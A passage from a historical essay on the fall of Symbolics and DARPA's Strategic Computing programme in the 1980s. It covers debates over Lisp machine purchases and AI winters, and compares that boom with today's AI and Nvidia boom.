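Jay Wurts, the next chief executive, cut the workforce to 450, about half its size at the beginning of 1987. He put more effort into software and into boards that added an Ivory chip to another company's computer. The first board was for the Macintosh, and in 1989 Symbolics announced one for Sun workstations. The Sun board let Symbolics sell to people who had already chosen a Sun, but they needed a reason to pay for a second processor. Weinreb thought the company kept picking the wrong partners, betting first on the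 Macintosh and much later on DEC's Alpha processor when it should have chosen Intel.

In 1991 the board replaced Wurts with Kenneth Tarpey, who sold parts of the company and shifted most of the rest to software. Symbolics began to rewrite some of its Lisp products in C++. It was still paying for the unwanted buildings.

Symbolics filed for bankruptcy protection on 27 January 1993, according to its later report to the financial regulator (Symbolics 1996), though Phillips gives the date as 28 January. The company kept operating while it looked for new investors and talked to at least fifteen possible buyers. In August 1995, Princeton Capital Finance bought nearly everything that remained for about $535,000, less than two days' revenue in fiscal 1986. Ordinary creditors, who had claimed about $11.7 million, received nothing, and neither did the shareholders.

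## Promises, warnings and lessons

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, used Japan's Fifth Generation project to sell Strategic Computing to Congress, although he did not think the project was a serious threat to the United States. Roland and Shiman report that Cooper and Robert Kahn visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong technical approach. Cooper later confessed that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He also said that he had gone to Japan to gather material for it.

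Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He expected Japan to do to the American computer industry what it had done to the car industry. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the programme, and Battista recommended spending more.

The fear was misplaced, because the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the ten years of Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman give the programme only part of the credit.

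The programme also won support because people could see in it what they wanted, whether an answer to Japan, a plan for faster computers or simply "a pot of money". At a 1985 conference, one participant called it a success already because "we've got the money". The programme's vagueness helped Cooper at first, but it left no agreed way to judge the results.

### Brooks and Everett dissent

In December 1984 the Defense Science Board endorsed DARPA's plans for using the new computers in war, but two members of its panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, had serious doubts. Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers and written *The Mythical Man-Month*, a famous book about managing large software projects. Everett was president of MITRE, a company formed to help build the SAGE air defence system.

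Both men doubted that AI was as ready for use as DARPA suggested. Everett thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed computing power. Brooks wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". He feared that a generation of talented young scientists would waste their time on real problems that nobody could solve yet or on toy problems too simple to matter.

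Brooks suggested that DARPA instead promote "super microcomputers", which commercial competition was already improving. Roland and Shiman think he had foreseen an important development that Strategic Computing neither anticipated nor led. The Sun workstations that DARPA's researchers were soon requesting fit his description well.

Brooks's advice had little effect. Congress had approved the programme a year earlier, DARPA had already ordered its first Symbolics machines, and his proposal was in an appendix to a generally favourable report.

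### A panel on the "dark ages"

AI researchers were also worried. They held a panel discussion at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the full discussion. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that the conference was starting to feel like a trade show.

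Drew McDermott of Yale University opened by describing a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles would not drive, every AI start-up would fail, and Texas Instruments and other large companies would lose interest. Researchers would hurry to rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely.

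His colleague Roger Schank was more worried, especially about large companies. Many had set up AI groups whose members had learned the subject from books. Schank expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to Pentagon officials more senior than anyone at DARPA. He also said a DARPA representative had told him the agency had more research money than researchers to fund.

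Ronald Ohlander spoke for DARPA a few months after it had approved his first order for thirty Symbolics machines. He expected many failures, but also enough "key successes" to keep people interested. He had seen the same thing in the Navy, where nearly every computer project he looked at had run into trouble but the government kept buying. He predicted a shake-out among expert system companies and in "machine areas", which presumably included the makers of Lisp machines. He thought government funding would continue and probably increase.

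An audience member reminded Ohlander that DARPA had cut back its speech recognition research in the 1970s, after a five-year project that people considered a failure. He replied that the chances of this happening again were "nil", partly because Cooper supported AI so strongly.

Ohlander correctly predicted the shake-out, and his prediction about funding held for about three years. But the funding was less secure than he had thought, because it depended on one enthusiastic director, Cooper, who left DARPA in 1985. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office two years later, cut the agency's budget for AI and robotics by about a third.

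John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built the expert system that configured DEC's computers, made the best argument against a coming winter. He did not see why disappointed customers would turn against AI. He thought a manager who had expected a perfect program and got a useful but flawed one would learn what the technology could do. As long as a reasonable share of projects succeeded, others would keep trying.

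This assumes that enough customers get something useful. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than his own, McDermott named several but admitted he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. Phillips later concluded that very few of the decade's expert systems went into use.

### The government as an early customer

A company that sells mainly to government-funded buyers can mistake their orders for a lasting market. Thinking Machines, which Danny Hillis co-founded to build his Connection Machine, is a clearer example than Symbolics because more is known about its dependence on DARPA. The agency paid for the prototype, then bought the finished computers and gave them to its researchers.

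By 1993 Thinking Machines and Intel together had about two-thirds of the commercial market for computers with very large numbers of processors. Critics attributed this to favouritism at DARPA. That May, Congress's auditors found that the agency had not taken part in any major purchase of new machines from the two companies' rivals, and that the software was still too primitive to make such computers useful. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. According to Roland and Shiman, some people believe that DARPA's support had protected it from the market for too long.

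Intel took DARPA money to build the same kind of computer as Thinking Machines, but it was not seriously harmed because it also had a huge business in ordinary chips. Thinking Machines was vulnerable because it had little else to sell.

Public buyers have also helped to start successful industries. The American armed forces were at first the main customers for computers and the main supporters of computer research. If they had waited for a commercial market before buying, that market would probably have taken much longer to develop. Civilian demand later grew so large that the military fell behind. In 1979 the Pentagon began a programme, planned to cost $320.5 million over six years, to bring its chips up to the commercial standard. An executive at Westinghouse, one of the contractors, said that no American weapon of the time had electronics as sophisticated as those in video games.

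The early computer makers did well because businesses also wanted computers and had their own money to spend on them. Haigh makes a similar comparison between expert systems and relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas in research laboratories and were sold by start-ups with close ties to universities. Oracle and other database companies prospered because many businesses found a permanent use for their products.

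Companies that bought expert system software to replace experts often had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. DEC, which claimed that two of the systems saved it more than $40 million a year, could afford this, but few other companies could. Repeat orders from customers spending their own money would therefore have been a better sign of a lasting market than the size of the first orders.

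How far this applies to Symbolics depends on how much of the boom the government paid for. Private companies also spent a great deal during what Haigh calls a "government-funded AI bubble". *Implications for AI Research* (Senator 2026), which compares the expert systems boom with the present one, puts investment in AI at around $1 billion in 1985 alone, an amount that Strategic Computing took ten years to spend. The member companies of the research consortium MCC paid to join and funded the research they wanted, although Haigh describes it as sponsored by the government. DARPA's money and Cooper's warnings about Japan may have encouraged some of this private spending, but the government did not pay for most of the boom.

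### Was DARPA wrong to buy Lisp machines?

Roland and Shiman harshly criticize the Machine Acquisition Program. They argue that DARPA's AI researchers were out of touch with developments in computer hardware, and that the agency followed them "blindly down a dead end". Ohlander objected that DARPA had simply bought what people asked for. They accept that he had a point, but they think his defense damages DARPA's reputation for foresight. The agency's managers and researchers belonged to the same small community, which was as likely to reinforce its members' mistakes as to correct them.

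Good Science Project focuses on who bore the risk. Since DARPA was paying, researchers had little reason to suggest waiting three years for something better. DARPA's managers also had information that the researchers lacked. The agency was funding work on new chips and computer designs, and some of its projects relied on computers becoming ten or a hundred times as powerful by 1990. The managers should have suspected that a machine bought in 1984 would soon look slow.

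Good Science Project contrasts these purchases with MOSIS, the DARPA service that let researchers share the cost of making experimental chips. MOSIS paid manufacturers to run their own equipment, so if a process went out of date, it could send its next designs to another firm, whereas DARPA was left owning its old Lisp machines. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers can send a chip design away to be made, but they need a computer on their desks every day.

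By a rough estimate, DARPA could have saved about $6 million by waiting to buy workstations instead of Lisp machines. It spent roughly $8.4 million on its 99 or so Lisp machines. The same number of workstations, at a third or a quarter of the price, would have cost $2.1 million to $2.8 million.

Its researchers would then have gone without computers of their own for up to two years. But $6 million was less than two months of DARPA's planned budget for AI research, so the Lisp machines were probably worth the extra money if they saved the researchers even two months. Good Science Project similarly argues that the purchases made sense if DARPA needed its applications projects to start quickly and understood that the machines might not last. Cooper certainly wanted a quick start, but it is less clear whether he and Ohlander had thought about the risk.

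Some of the AI research proved useful. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI. They give no calculation to support it. Even if the claim is true, it does not prove that developing DART required Lisp machines in 1984.

DARPA's forecast was poor, but the mistake was fairly cheap and the agency corrected it quickly. Roland and Shiman call the wider effort to supply researchers with equipment, which included the Lisp machines and MOSIS, a "virtually unalloyed good".

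### How severe was the AI winter?

Most accounts of the 1980s conclude that AI researchers should promise less. Senator writes that excitement about expert systems overrode careful analysis of what they could do and led to a winter in which research funding and commercial investment both fell. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise attributes AI winters to researchers who promised too much and funders who then lost faith.

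Historians do not agree on how many AI winters there have been. Bender describes American cuts after a critical report on machine translation in 1966, and British cuts after another in 1973. Senator dates the first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh rejects the idea of a first winter because the number of people working on AI grew steadily during the 1970s. Both sides can be partly right, since a field may lose some sponsors while still attracting students.

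Haigh accepts that a winter followed the 1980s boom, and thinks it lasted two decades. But the evidence in his *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, suggests that it affected companies much more than universities. Investors stopped funding start-ups, and AI groups inside large companies lost their prestige. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Research grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers.

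Haigh found no evidence that universities stopped teaching AI or that many established professors left the field. In 1991, well into the AI winter, the two main American computing societies listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computer science student should study.

Some of the decline was only a change of name. Companies went on using hand-written rules to automate decisions, but in the 1990s they called this "business logic". IBM researchers had been training speech recognition programs on huge collections of text since the 1970s. Their statistical methods became standard in the field by about 1992, but IBM did not call this work AI. Counting papers or conferences with "artificial intelligence" in the title therefore exaggerates how much research stopped. Haigh warns that his evidence comes mainly from the United States and Britain. In South Korea, funding and publications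 on AI rose steadily during the same years.

The winter also did the field some good, because as researchers lost confidence in rules and logic, they became more willing to try other approaches. These included neural networks, which AI textbooks had dropped. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the revival of this method, left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in SDI, and Canada became the centre of his research. SDI may therefore have had a lasting effect on AI by driving one of its most important researchers out of the United States.

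Cooper had insisted on promising specific products because promising less might have meant getting no money at all, and he was probably right. Roland and Shiman object more to what happened afterwards. They think perhaps 85 per cent of DARPA's projects fail, and that the agency has therefore become practised at hiding failures. When Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, "only the accountants noticed". They recommend that Congress require a review at the end of any research programme this large.

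Such a review might have been more favourable than DARPA feared. Roland and Shiman find that the work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded its goals, while expert systems and computer vision were the greatest disappointments. The programme failed to combine its parts into an intelligent machine, but they judge that it probably spent its money at least as well as most government research programmes.

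### Lisp processors and Nvidia's chips

Lisp machines lost to ordinary workstations, but special hardware does not always lose to general hardware. Most AI models run on Nvidia's graphics processors, and in June 2024 Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world, as Haigh notes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM.

One reason for the difference is that these processors run neural networks, which mainly multiply large tables of numbers. Suppose one layer takes in 1,000 numbers and produces another 1,000, each calculated from all the inputs. This requires a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. A chip with 10,000 simple multiplying circuits could finish them in 100 rounds.

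A Lisp program usually has to work in sequence, because each item it examines in a list determines where it looks next. Roland and Shiman explain that most problems in 1980s AI were like this and difficult to divide among many processors. A Symbolics machine could make each step faster, for example by checking types while it added, but it could not do thousands of steps at once.

The small speed gain from tag hardware limited how long its advantage could last. If standard processors double in speed every eighteen months, they make up the 1.3-fold gain that Steenkiste and Hennessy estimated in about seven months, whereas they would need ten years to catch up with a chip a hundred times as fast.

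Nvidia also had more customers. People were buying its graphics processors to play video games long before AI companies wanted them, so gamers had already paid for much of the design work. Symbolics had no comparable second market. Senator also says that today's AI chips are part of the same systems as other computing equipment. Customers add them to ordinary computers, whereas for most of the 1980s a Symbolics customer had to buy a separate machine with its own operating system. Symbolics started selling boards for other companies' computers only after its sales had collapsed.

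Nvidia's chips are closer in design to the Connection Machine, which had tens of thousands of processors, than to Lisp machines. The Connection Machine's failure shows that parallel hardware needs suitable work to succeed. The main method for training neural networks with several layers became widely known in 1986, but it needed far more data and computing power than researchers then had. Until they had both, there was no large AI market for a machine that could multiply thousands of numbers at once.

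### The 1980s and the current boom

In 2025 and 2026, several writers compared the two booms. The most obvious difference is size. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

| | 1980s boom | Current boom |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024 |
| Revenue of a leading hardware company | Symbolics: $114.2 million in its best year | Nvidia: $115.8 billion in one quarter |
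| Profit from each dollar of revenue | Symbolics: 5 to 12 cents in one good quarter | Nvidia: 56 cents in the same quarter |
| Main source of money, according to Haigh | Government | Investors |

Nvidia now takes in as much in about two hours as Symbolics did in its best year. The investment figures come from Senator. Prices roughly tripled between 1985 and 2024, so investment grew more than eightyfold after inflation.

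The buyers have also changed. Senator writes that the buyers of special hardware in the 1980s were mainly research laboratories. This leaves out customers such as American Express but is broadly true of the early market. Large technology companies now buy AI chips in enormous numbers, and many have other profitable businesses. They depend less on any one government programme than Symbolics's customers did.

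But some of them are still spending other people's money. The bank Société Générale estimated that Meta, Alphabet and Oracle would together need to raise $86 billion in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles, told Tech Brew (2025) that analysts and investors were worried about a "somewhat circular" deal between Nvidia and OpenAI. In such a deal, Nvidia could invest $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, which would raise Nvidia's revenue by $10 billion without any money from an outside buyer.

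This is the closest modern parallel to the subsidised market for Lisp machines. In both cases, sales figures can make demand from independent customers look stronger than it is. The important number is the share of Nvidia's revenue that ultimately comes from people and companies that pay to use AI, which total revenue does not show.

Share prices are a poor guide too. In January 2026, Fortune reported that Nvidia's shares traded at less than 50 times its annual earnings, while those of Cisco, the networking equipment maker, had traded at more than 200 times earnings at one point in 2000. Bullish investors took this as a sign that the AI boom was healthier than the dot-com boom. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026) reported that an index of chip companies had since lost a quarter of its value in two months. Yet Nvidia's revenue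 had doubled in a year, whereas Symbolics' revenue stopped growing and then fell when the company got into trouble.

Haigh argues that investors can lose heavily even when a technology succeeds. Railways transformed the United States in the nineteenth century, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them. Cisco was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its sales and profits are higher now, but by 2025 it was no longer among the fifty most valuable. A fall in the value of AI companies would therefore not prove that AI was useless.

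Senator cites one survey in which 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one purpose, and an MIT study in which 95 per cent of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. Both can be true, because a company with one successful use and many failed trials would count towards both figures. Haigh wrote in 2025 that few if any companies had shown large savings from generative AI. He also tested ChatGPT on altered versions of a well-known logic puzzle, and it got them wrong. Those tests are badly out of date, since AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

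Expert systems also needed separate hand-written rules for each task, so one that detected credit card fraud couldn't help diagnose an illness. A language model learns from a huge collection of text, and a bank and a hospital can both use the same one. They still have to connect it to their own records and check its answers, which may explain some of the failed trials, but they don't have to write all the rules from scratch.
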